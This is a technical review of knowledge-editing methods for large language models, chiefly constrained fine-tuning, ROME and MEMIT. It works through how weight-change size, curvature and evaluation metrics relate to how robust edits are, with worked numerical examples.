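# Small weight changes and the robustness of knowledge edits in large language models

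## What a knowledge edit is and what "small" and "robust" mean

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to the weights of a trained language model that makes the model state a new fact. Developers want such edits because models contain errors and go out of date, and retraining for every correction is too expensive. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, as changing a chosen set of facts while keeping the model's accuracy on all the others. It also proposed changing the weights as little as possible. Researchers have since applied that principle to runs of 10,000 edits and more, but they have defined a small change in quite different ways.

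### From a prompt to changed weights

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) takes the triple (Chrome, was developed by, Google) and replaces "Google" with "Apple". The new fact is false. Researchers normally use false facts because a model cannot have learned them in training, so any success must come from the edit.

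A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies k to produce the block's output v = Wk, called the value.

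Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed interpreting W as a memory in which the key represents the subject and the value represents what the model recalls about it. Their evidence came from 1,000 factual prompts to GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject's name with noise, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, in the middle layers, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The feed-forward blocks clearly matter for recall, but other parts of the network may also contribute.

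To make the Chrome edit, the editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Chrome", each with a different random opening, and records the key at the name's last token, "rome". It averages these recordings to get the key k for the edit. To find the target value v′, it freezes all weights, substitutes a trial vector for the block's output at that token, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "Apple" a high probability after "Chrome was developed by". Meng and colleagues also penalize changes in the model's predictions after "Chrome is a", so that the model still treats Chrome as a browser. The residual is the gap between v′ and the present value Wk. Finally, the editor computes the update, a matrix Δ that it adds to W so that (W + Δ)k = v′.

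Methods of this kind are called locate-then-edit. The best known are ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. Most later methods spread the residual over several layers. For example, *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B.

In the last step, each row of Δ has to satisfy one equation in 14,336 unknowns, because a key in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 entries. Infinitely many updates therefore write the same fact, but they differ in their effects on other keys. Requiring a small update is one way to choose among them.

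### Batch and sequential editing

Batch editing solves for many facts together and changes the weights once. Sequential editing applies one edit at a time, computing each on the already edited model. Many experiments combine the two by applying a sequence of batches, so the batch size determines how many times the weights change. For example, 10,000 facts take 10,000 updates at batch size 1 and 50 at batch size 200.

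Park and colleagues used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts into LLaMA3-8B at each of three batch sizes. With batches of 100, 76.2% of the edits succeeded. When they wrote the facts in batches of 10 or one at a time, no edits succeeded, and the model also lost every neighbouring fact they checked. Researchers use the term "collapse" for cases where new edits fail and the model loses both earlier edits and its general language ability. AlphaEdit, a later method, kept its success rate above 96% at all three batch sizes, so small batches don't always cause collapse.

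### What "small" can refer to

The size of a weight change can mean at least five quantities. Below, W₀ is the original weight matrix and Wₙ is the matrix after n edits.

- The norm of one update, ‖Δ‖, where "norm" means some measure of a matrix's size.
- Total drift, ‖Wₙ − W₀‖, the distance from the original weights after all edits so far. *BetaEdit* (2026) tracks it over 2,000 editing steps.
- The norm of the edited matrix itself, ‖Wₙ‖. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) plots its growth in LLaMA3-8B, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses the ratio ‖Wₙ‖/‖W₀‖.
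- The number of weights that change at all. A method called RECT lowers it by setting the small entries of each update to zero.
- The disturbance of preserved keys. The editor collects keys from ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, as the columns of a matrix K₀ and measures how far their values move: ‖(Wₙ − W₀)K₀‖².

The first three are easy to confuse, and one can be small while another is large. Suppose an editor applies 1,000 updates, each of norm 1. If they all point in the same direction, total drift is 1,000. If they are mutually perpendicular, it is about 32, and if later updates undo earlier ones, it may be close to zero. A limit on the size of each update is therefore little help in estimating drift unless one also knows how the updates' directions relate. The norm of the edited matrix is also a poor measure of drift. A matrix of norm 100 that drifts by 30 in a perpendicular direction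 ends up with a norm of about 104, and a matrix can drift far with no change in norm. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proves limits on the growth of ‖Wₙ‖, the norm of the edited matrix, for several types of editor, but these limits bound drift only loosely.

The size of an update also depends on the norm used to measure it, and three norms are common. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The largest-entry norm (L∞) is the largest absolute value of any entry. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The table compares three possible updates to a two-by-two matrix, with each update's rows in brackets.

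| Update | Frobenius norm | Largest entry | Spectral norm | Weights changed | Shift in the value for key (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |

All three updates have the same Frobenius norm. A limit on the largest entry would favour the two lower rows, a limit on the number of weights changed would favour the top row, and a limit on the spectral norm would favour the bottom row. The last column doesn't match any of these rankings. The middle update leaves the value for the key (1, −1) unchanged but shifts the value for (1, 1) by 2.83, more than either of the others. For a single ROME edit, the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal because the update has rank one and so has only one nonzero singular value. The two norms differ once many edits add up.

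*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) shows that if the preserved keys are perpendicular to each other and of length one, the total squared change in their outputs equals the squared Frobenius norm of the change in weights. The keys must also cover every input direction for this to hold. Real keys are far from meeting these conditions. Liu and colleagues collected about 40 million keys from layer 8 of each of two models and found that the top 1% of singular values, which measure how strongly the keys load on each direction, made up over 23% of the total. Weight changes with the same norm can therefore have large or small effects on the model's output for ordinary text, depending on their direction.

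Even the disturbance measure does not reliably predict damage. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their method sometimes disturbed the preserved keys more than a history-aware version of MEMIT did, yet still kept more unrelated facts intact. This happened early in the LLaMA3-8B runs and late in the GPT-J runs.

### The two claims

Advocates of small weight changes make two separate claims about robustness. The first is that small changes protect against damage from later edits, so that the model still produces the first edited fact after a thousand more edits and does not collapse. The second is that they limit wrong behaviour on inputs the edit is not meant to affect. An edit is meant to affect its own prompt and rewordings of it, but not facts about similar subjects, unrelated questions or other tasks.

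Zhu and colleagues' original argument bears directly on only the second claim. They wanted to limit the loss of accuracy over all unedited facts. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, so they limited the distance between the new and old weights instead, reasoning that a model's errors change continuously with its weights. This is sound, but continuity only guarantees a small change in errors when the new weights are close enough to the old ones, and it doesn't determine how close that is. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) objected early on, in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit even when the distance is limited, so that the model fails on both rewordings and unrelated inputs.

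The first claim needs a further step. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that sequential editing is hard because small side effects accumulate and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. Suppose an edit has stored the value v′ under the key k, and the updates after it sum to a matrix S. The model now retrieves v′ + Sk. Whether the edit survives depends on the shift Sk, which does not depend on the size of the first edit and can be no larger than the spectral norm of S times the length of k. So if smallness protects an edit, the protection comes mainly from the smallness of the edits that follow.

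### Test sets and scores

CounterFact, one of the two datasets used in most experiments, was built by Meng and colleagues and has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to write into the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, with the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Two paraphrase prompts reword it, for example as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbourhood prompts are about other bodies that really are based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. These subjects are deliberately close to the edited one, because an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect close subjects.

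The other dataset, zsRE, consists of questions and true answers. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer is 1958. The record also includes a clumsy rewording about the tank's "launch" and one unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The unrelated questions are a weak test of whether an edit has damaged the model. Meng and colleagues found that they hardly detected such damage, because a randomly chosen question is seldom about anything closely related to the edited fact.

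Researchers compute three scores from these records. Efficacy, also called reliability, is the share of edits that succeed on their own prompt. The paraphrase score, also called generality or generalization, is the share of edits that hold when the prompt is reworded. The neighbourhood score, also called specificity or locality, is the share of nearby unedited facts that stay unchanged.

General-ability tests measure damage beyond the neighbouring facts. Park and colleagues average a model's scores on MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that includes judging sentiment, grammaticality and whether one sentence follows from another. *KLOD* (2026) combines MMLU and a sentiment task with school mathematics, open questions and translation. A model can score nearly as well on these tests as it did before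 editing and still have a low neighbourhood score. In Park and colleagues' run of 1,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT lowered LLaMA3-8B's general score only from 63.4 to 60.8, but just 28.2% of the neighbouring facts survived.

### Different scores under the same name

Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, complained that studies of editing's side effects use inconsistent metrics. Efficacy, for example, is defined in several ways. Meng and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. "Glasgow" only has to be more probable than "Ankara", even if a third word is more probable than both. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes this kind of comparison as the widely used metric, and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026)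 still uses it. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and Park and colleagues require the model to generate it. KLOD scores each token separately, giving the model the correct preceding tokens each time, so an answer with three of its four tokens right scores 0.75.

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits in several ways to measure how much the scoring method matters. When MEMIT edited GPT-J on CounterFact in batches of 16, its accuracy over all test prompts was 0.866 by probability comparison, 0.462 by searching the generated text for the answer and 0.312 by token-level top choice. MEMIT ranked first of four editors by probability comparison and last by token-level top choice. The unedited model already scored 0.614 by probability comparison, which means much of MEMIT's 0.866 did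 not come from the edits.

An unedited model's neighbourhood score depends on how it is measured. Before any edit, GPT-J scores 83.0 on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts by Meng and colleagues' comparison of probabilities and 14.3 by Liu and colleagues' top-answer rule. Park and colleagues keep only facts that the model already answers correctly, so their starting score is 100. A score of 70 after editing would be a modest loss on Meng and colleagues' scale, almost five times the unedited model's score by the top-answer rule, and a loss of nearly a third of the tested facts on Park and colleagues' scale.

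## Fine-tuning with a limit on how far weights may move

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It is the simplest way to change a fact, and researchers used it before they had formulas for computing an update. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in masked words, on a few facts they wanted to change. BERT learned most of the new facts but forgot almost everything else the researchers tested. To reduce this forgetting, they limited how far the weights could move.

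### From a bound on the loss to a limit on distance

Write θ for the model's weights and θ₀ for their original values. Let C(θ) be the model's average loss on training sentences about the changed facts, and U(θ) its average loss on sentences about the unchanged facts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the masked word. Zhu and colleagues first stated the problem as

minimize C(θ) subject to U(θ) − U(θ₀) ≤ ε,

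so that the loss on unchanged facts may rise by at most a small amount ε.

Checking this condition during training is expensive. T-REx, one of their two datasets, has 34,039 facts and almost 1.3 million training sentences. An editor changing 32 facts needs about 1,200 of those sentences to teach the new facts, but nearly all the rest to check the old ones. They therefore replaced the condition with one on the weights:

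minimize C(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ.

This version needs no data about the unchanged facts, and its cost grows only with the number of changes.

They solved it by projected gradient descent, which repeats two operations. The first is an ordinary training step on the changed facts, for which they used the Adam optimizer. The second, the projection, moves the weights to the nearest point within the limit if the step took them outside it. With a Euclidean limit, the projection shrinks the whole displacement θ − θ₀ without changing its direction. With a largest-entry limit, it clips each weight separately to the range from θ₀ − δ to θ₀ + δ. Suppose two weights have moved by 0.006 and 0.001 and the limit is 0.004. Clipping leaves moves of 0.004 and 0.001, while the Euclidean projection leaves about 0.0039 and 0.0007.

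The limit δ applies to the total distance from the original weights, however many training steps there are. But Zhu and colleagues edited all their facts in a single training run, so their experiments don't test whether such a limit helps earlier edits survive later ones.

### Why a short move can be safe, and why a long one can be too

An inequality makes the continuity argument for this substitution precise. Suppose that near θ₀ the loss on unchanged facts changes by at most G per unit of distance:

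|U(θ) − U(θ₀)| ≤ G‖θ − θ₀‖.

If the weights move no farther than ε/G, the loss rises by at most ε. For example, if G is 50 and the acceptable rise is 0.1, a limit of 0.002 is enough. But G is unknown for a real network, so Zhu and colleagues chose the limit δ by trying several values.

A second-order expansion gives a sharper picture. With Δθ = θ − θ₀,

U(θ) − U(θ₀) ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where g is the gradient of the loss at θ₀ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training has already minimized the loss on the unchanged facts, g is zero and only the curvature term remains. Zhu and colleagues gave this form in an appendix, arguing that the original weights should still be at a minimum for the other facts when only a few facts change. They also tried an approximate curvature limit based on Fisher information,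 which did no better than the largest-entry limit.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the same expansion to bound how much a network forgets of one task when it learns another. The old task's loss rises by at most about ½λ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. The loss rises by that much only if the weights move exactly along that direction.

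Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the second by 1, ten times as far, raises it by only 0.005. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.005 in every direction, a distance limit has to be 0.01, which rules out that harmless move of 1. A tight enough limit on distance is therefore sufficient for a small change in loss, but not necessary. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) points out that even small updates along high-curvature directions can substantially raise the loss on old tasks.

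In a network with millions of weights, a random move is almost perpendicular to the steepest direction, so the bound is usually loose. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the average curvature over all directions may then predict forgetting better than the largest curvature. But fine-tuning on new facts doesn't move the weights randomly. The new facts contradict old ones, and the training steps may well favour directions that matter for related knowledge.

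They trained small image classifiers on two tasks in turn, using settings for each task that led to either flat or sharp minima. With flat settings for both tasks, average forgetting was 1.6. Sharp settings for the second task alone raised it to 4.8, and sharp settings for the first task alone raised it to 12.5. So the curvature of the loss around the old solution affected forgetting more than the way the network learned the new task.

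The assumption that g is zero is doubtful for large language models. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually stop training before convergence, and that any dataset an editor uses to check old abilities is only a stand-in for the original training data. If g is not zero, a small move changes the loss in proportion to the move's size, not its square. They therefore measure damage with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the loss change that is proportional to the change in the model's outputs and again leaves a curvature term. The derivation then no longer requires a fully trained model, but the subtracted part of the loss change still occurs in the edited model.

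### What a largest-entry limit allows

Zhu and colleagues tried both kinds of limit and found that the largest-entry version gave consistently more stable results than the Euclidean one. The two allow very different changes. Consider a matrix with 10 million entries and a limit of δ on each. If every entry moves by the full amount, the Frobenius norm of the change is

√(10,000,000 × δ²) ≈ 3,162δ.

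With δ = 0.001, total drift can reach about 3.2 even though no weight moves by more than 0.001. A Frobenius limit of 3.2 would allow the same change, but it would also allow one weight to move by 3.2 while the others did not change. The largest-entry limit prevents such a large change to a single weight, which may be part of why it was more stable.

The effect on the model's outputs also depends on the signs of the weight changes. Suppose the matrix has 2,500 rows and 4,000 columns and every entry moves up or down by δ. If the signs are random, the change can stretch an input vector by a factor of at most about 113δ. If every row has the same pattern of signs, the factor can reach 3,162δ. Both changes exactly meet the limit on the largest entry and have the same Frobenius norm, but the second can disturb a value 28 times as much as the first. Since training pushes weights in a consistent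 direction, the pattern it produces is probably not random.

### The experiments on BERT

Zhu and colleagues changed a fact by replacing its object with another of the same kind. For example, they might change the dancer Natalie Lowe's birthplace from Sydney to London. They trained the model on Wikipedia sentences with the city masked and tested it with a differently worded sentence about her birthplace. Their accuracy on changed facts is therefore closer to what later studies call a paraphrase score than to efficacy.

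Most of the runs used BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights and 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The model was first fine-tuned on all the original T-REx facts, which raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 50.5%. It was then fine-tuned on the changed facts, one block at a time, and the results were averaged over five runs.

| Facts changed | Block | Limit on weights | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts |
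|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | none | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 5 | none | 77.5% | 15.1% |
| 32 | 11 | none | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 11 | largest entry | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0 | largest entry | 72.9% | 21.1% |
| 512 | 5 | largest entry | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| 512 | 11 | largest entry | 69.9% | 14.7% |

With 32 changed facts in block 11, the limit lowered accuracy on the new facts by less than five points and kept accuracy on the old ones more than 42 points higher. This was strong evidence in 2020 that keeping the weights close to their original values prevents a lot of damage. But accuracy on the unchanged facts still fell from 50.5% to 43.4%, so the model lost about 2,400 correct answers among some 34,000 facts while learning about 25 new ones.

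Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128, 512 and 2,048 facts, and on a second dataset built from zsRE. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, especially on the unchanged facts. In block 11, going from 32 to 512 facts cut accuracy by eight points on the changed facts and by almost 29 on the unchanged facts. The best block to edit also moved from the last to the first, in both BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large. They attributed the decline to the small capacity of a single block, but tuning the whole network under a limit did worse than tuning the best single block.

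Another possible explanation is that the model forgot old facts because it no longer saw them in training. To test this, the researchers filled half of each training batch with sentences about unchanged facts, while keeping the limit on the weights. With 512 changed facts, this made almost no difference in block 11 and lowered accuracy on unchanged facts in blocks 0 and 5, to 8.7% in block 5. Training went through the changed facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the sentences about unchanged facts, so it still heavily favored the new facts. When the researchers sampled sentences at random from the whole modified dataset, accuracy on the changed facts was only about 50%.

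Results for other architectures were mixed. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every block, reached 75.4% accuracy on 32 changed facts, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 48.0% to 25.6%. The loss may be larger because changing the weights in one block changes them in every block. FaE, a BERT model with a separate table of facts, did better. Rewriting only the table entries left accuracy on unchanged facts at 60.4% but produced the new answer just 46.9% of the time. Fine-tuning the weights that connect the table to the predictions, again under a limit, raised that rate to 75.0% and lowered accuracy on unchanged facts to 57.4%.

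### Choosing the limit

If δ is very small, the model cannot learn the new facts, and if it is very large, the limit has no effect. Zhu and colleagues reported results for three limits on BERT-Base without the preliminary fine-tuning, with 32 facts changed in block 0. The starting accuracy was 28.9%. The last two columns convert their percentages into approximate counts.

| Largest-entry limit | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts | New facts learned, of 32 | Old answers lost, net |
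|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% | 5 | 360 |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% | 19 | 1,800 |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% | 23 | 3,800 |

Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 made the model learn 14 more new facts but lose about 1,450 correct answers about unchanged facts. Doubling the limit again added four new facts and lost about 2,000 more correct answers. Zhu and colleagues picked the limit with the highest average of the two accuracies, which here was 0.004. In that average, the 32 changed facts together count as much as the 34,000 unchanged ones. This suits an editor for whom the new facts are very important, such as one removing private information, but if all facts count equally, it is best not to edit the model at all.

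At the chosen limit, this model lost 39% of its original accuracy on unchanged facts, compared with 14% for the model that had first been fine-tuned on those facts. A difference in this direction is expected from the second-order argument, which applies when the model starts at a minimum of the loss on unchanged facts. But the two models also had different blocks edited, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier fine-tuning.

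A good limit for one model is little help in choosing a limit for another. When Meng and colleagues later tested the method on GPT models, they settled on 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J.

### Limits on weights against limits on outputs

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, questioned whether distance between weights was the right thing to limit. They argued that networks are so nonlinear that a minimal change in the weights may produce completely different outputs for many inputs. They tested a limit on the largest change to any single weight, using BERT for fact-checking and BART, a transformer that generates text, for question answering.

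In De Cao and colleagues' experiments on BART, the benefit of the limit depended on how many layers they tuned. With every layer tuned, the limit raised the share of other answers that stayed the same from 67.6% to 95.6%, but cut the share of successful edits from 100% to 80.7%. With only the first layer tuned, it raised the share of unchanged answers only from 91.4% to 92.9%, and edit success still fell by 17 points. In fact-checking, the limit did not reduce edit success. They attributed this difference to the form of the output, since a slight shift in weights can change which generated answer ranks highest, whereas a true-or-false probability can move a long way without crossing the threshold.

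They also trained a second network to predict the weight changes for an edit, and compared two constraints on it. One limited the Euclidean size of the weight change. The other limited the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's output probabilities had moved from the original ones on other inputs. With the weight constraint, 99.1% of the question-answering edits succeeded, but only 46.7% of other answers stayed the same. With the output constraint, 94.7% of edits succeeded and 98.7% of other answers stayed the same. The size of this gap partly depends on how tight each constraint was.

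Later research on fine-tuning for whole tasks gave similar results. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and looked for what predicted how much each one forgot. The size of the weight change did not predict forgetting consistently. KL divergence from the original model on the new task was a better predictor, accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks, and models with larger divergence did not always forget more.

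Fine-tuning had meanwhile become a weak baseline in editing research. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributed this to flaws in the usual implementations. Its method, LocFT-BF, changes weights only in a well-chosen part of the network and trains on all the edits together in shuffled batches. It scaled to 100,000 edits and to models with 72 billion parameters.

But restricting training to one matrix doesn't guarantee that nearby facts stay intact. *KLOD* tested LocFT-BF on 3,000 CounterFact edits to a single matrix of Llama3-8B-Instruct, and found an efficacy of 99.8% but a neighbourhood score of only 1.9%. KLOD's own method tunes the same matrix with a different objective. It stops raising the probability of a new answer once that reaches 85%, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other words. It also penalizes changes in the model's predictions at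 earlier positions in the prompt. With this objective, the neighbourhood score rose to 44.8% and efficacy was almost unchanged at 99.7%. The paraphrase score fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, so some of the gain came with weaker generalization.

KLOD's penalties apply to the edit's own sentences, so, like the distance limit, they need no data about unchanged facts. Ikram and colleagues returned to the original problem and limited the loss on text that represents the model's existing abilities. They computed and stored the curvature of that loss once, then removed the part of each fine-tuning step that lay in high-curvature directions. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 80.5% succeeded when the prompt included a question-answering context and 57.4% succeeded without it. The model's MMLU score stayed at 69.5, and its score on school mathematics rose from 73.5 to 76.0. With ordinary fine-tuning,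 46.8% of the edits succeeded with the context, and the mathematics score fell to 50.0.

A distance limit replaced the loss bound in 2020 because it took less computation. In these experiments, computation was no longer much of an obstacle. The 3,000 edits took about four minutes, and as few as 100 text samples were enough to estimate the curvature and keep the model's general abilities largely intact.

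## Edits solved as the smallest change that writes the fact

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate the weight update with a formula instead of training it step by step. Both find the update that writes the fact while changing the matrix's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible. They don't minimize the change in the weights themselves, which is often larger than it needs to be.

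### Finding the target value

When ROME searches for the target value v′ by gradient descent, Meng and colleagues put 20 random openings of five or ten tokens before the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on one context. They take at most 20 steps and stop early if the loss falls to 0.05, when the model gives the new answer a probability of about 95% or more. The openings also help in computing the key, and without them the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

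Many vectors would make the model answer "Apple". The descent stops at one that works well enough, which need not be the closest to the present value Wk. The length of the residual r = v′ − Wk therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the stopping rule. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, limited this length directly. MEMIT searches for a change to the hidden state, the running sum of the layers' outputs at a token. The paper capped the length of this change at three quarters of the hidden state's original length in GPT-J, and at three tenths in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

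The cap matters because every formula below takes the residual as given. Doubling the residual doubles the update and quadruples the squared disturbance to other outputs.

### The smallest change to the weights

The update has to satisfy Δk = r. Each row δ of Δ has its own equation, δ·k = rᵢ, where rᵢ is the matching entry of the residual. Split δ into a part along k and a part perpendicular to k. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to δ·k but makes the row longer, so the shortest row has no perpendicular part and equals rᵢkᵀ/‖k‖². Stacking the rows gives the update with the smallest Frobenius norm:

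Δ = r kᵀ / ‖k‖².

The smallest change has norm ‖r‖/‖k‖, the length of the residual divided by the length of the key. An edit needs a larger change, and is harder in this sense, when the value it needs is far from the current one. If the residual has length 10 and the key has length 5, no update with a norm below 2 can write the fact.

The same update shifts the value for any other key x by r(k·x)/‖k‖². If x has the same length as k and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the value for x moves by 30% of the residual. The update is harmless to ordinary text only if ordinary keys are nearly perpendicular to k, but it is computed without using those keys.

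### ROME and the smallest disturbance

ROME brings the ordinary keys into the calculation. Let x be a random key from ordinary text, and let C be the average of xxᵀ over such keys. This is the second-moment matrix, and it records how strongly ordinary keys load on each direction. The expected disturbance from an update is the average squared shift in the values of these keys:

E‖Δx‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ),

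where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. ROME minimizes this quantity subject to Δk = r. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = ΛkᵀC⁻¹.

Substituting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If C is the identity matrix, ROME's update reduces to the minimum-norm update. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* uses that special case to analyse how weights grow over many edits. For any other C, ROME's update is at least as large as the minimum-norm one, and the two are equal only when k is an eigenvector of C.

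The smallest possible disturbance is ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so the difficulty of an edit now also depends on the key's direction. Liu and colleagues divide kᵀC⁻¹k by the strength of the penalty on disturbance and call the result the edit's editability. It is higher when the key points in directions that ordinary keys rarely use.

Meng and colleagues derived the formula from a different starting point, and *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) repeats their derivation. They assumed that training had made W the best least-squares fit between a set of old keys and old values, and looked for the best fit that also stores the new pair. At such an optimum, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the old keys, so the extra error from an update is exactly its disturbance ‖ΔK‖², where K holds the old keys. Minimizing the error therefore gives the same update as minimizing the disturbance. Training on next-word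 prediction probably doesn't leave W at exactly this optimum, but even then the formula gives the update that least disturbs W's current outputs for the old keys.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the keys have two entries and the value has one. Ordinary keys are spread more widely along the first direction than along the second, with C = diag(9, 1). The edit has the key (1, 1) and the residual 1, so the two entries of the update must add up to 1.

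The minimum-norm update is (0.5, 0.5), with a norm of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and an expected disturbance of 9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5. For ROME's update, C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 10/9, which gives (0.1, 0.9), with a norm of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 and an expected disturbance of 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.9. ROME's update is 28% larger, but its expected disturbance is 64% lower because it puts most of the change in the coordinate where ordinary keys are small.

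The difference can be far greater when keys are more uneven. With C = diag(10,000, 1) and the key (10, 1), ROME's update is ten times as large as the minimum-norm update but causes only about 1% as much disturbance.

But this is an average over ordinary text, and ROME's update shifts the values for some keys more than the minimum-norm update does. In the first example, the value for the key (3, 0) shifts by 1.5 under the minimum-norm update and by 0.3 under ROME's. For the key (0, 3), the shifts are 1.5 and 2.7. ROME's update reduces errors on common keys by allowing larger ones on rare keys.

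### MEMIT and the balance between new and old

ROME writes one fact exactly. To write thousands together, MEMIT replaces the exact requirement with a second penalty. Let the columns of K₁ be the new facts' keys and the columns of R their residuals. MEMIT minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ E‖Δx‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance of ordinary outputs, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

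Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC) = RK₁ᵀ, so Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by e/(1 + e), where e = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ is the editability. This factor is below 1, so MEMIT writes only that share of the residual. The table continues the example with C = diag(9, 1).

| Method | Update | Frobenius norm | Share of residual written | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
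| Minimum norm | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 100% | 2.5 |
| ROME | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | 100% | 0.9 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.1 | (0.09, 0.83) | 0.83 | 92% | 0.76 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.05, 0.47) | 0.48 | 53% | 0.25 |

For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000. This is close to the average of xᵀC⁻¹x over ordinary keys, which always equals the number of entries in a key (16,384 in GPT-J). An edit with an average key would therefore have an editability of about 1.1, and MEMIT would write about half its residual in one layer. The share is higher if subject names have rarer keys than most tokens, as they probably do. When Meng and colleagues varied λ, larger values always improved the neighbourhood score and the fluency of the model's text but lowered efficacy and the paraphrase score. The best balance was at around 10,000.

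MEMIT handled large batches well. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, its efficacy was 98.9%, and the neighbourhood score fell from 83.5 to 73.7.

Whether a method writes a fact exactly or approximately matters little when it edits one fact at a time. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared ROME, which is exact, with MEMIT, which is approximate, on 1,000 facts from CounterFact, editing a single layer. In GPT-J, both had an overall score of 92.3. In Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 91.7 and MEMIT 90.9. They also developed EMMET, which extends ROME's exact requirement to batches, and found that it performed much like MEMIT with up to 10,000 facts.

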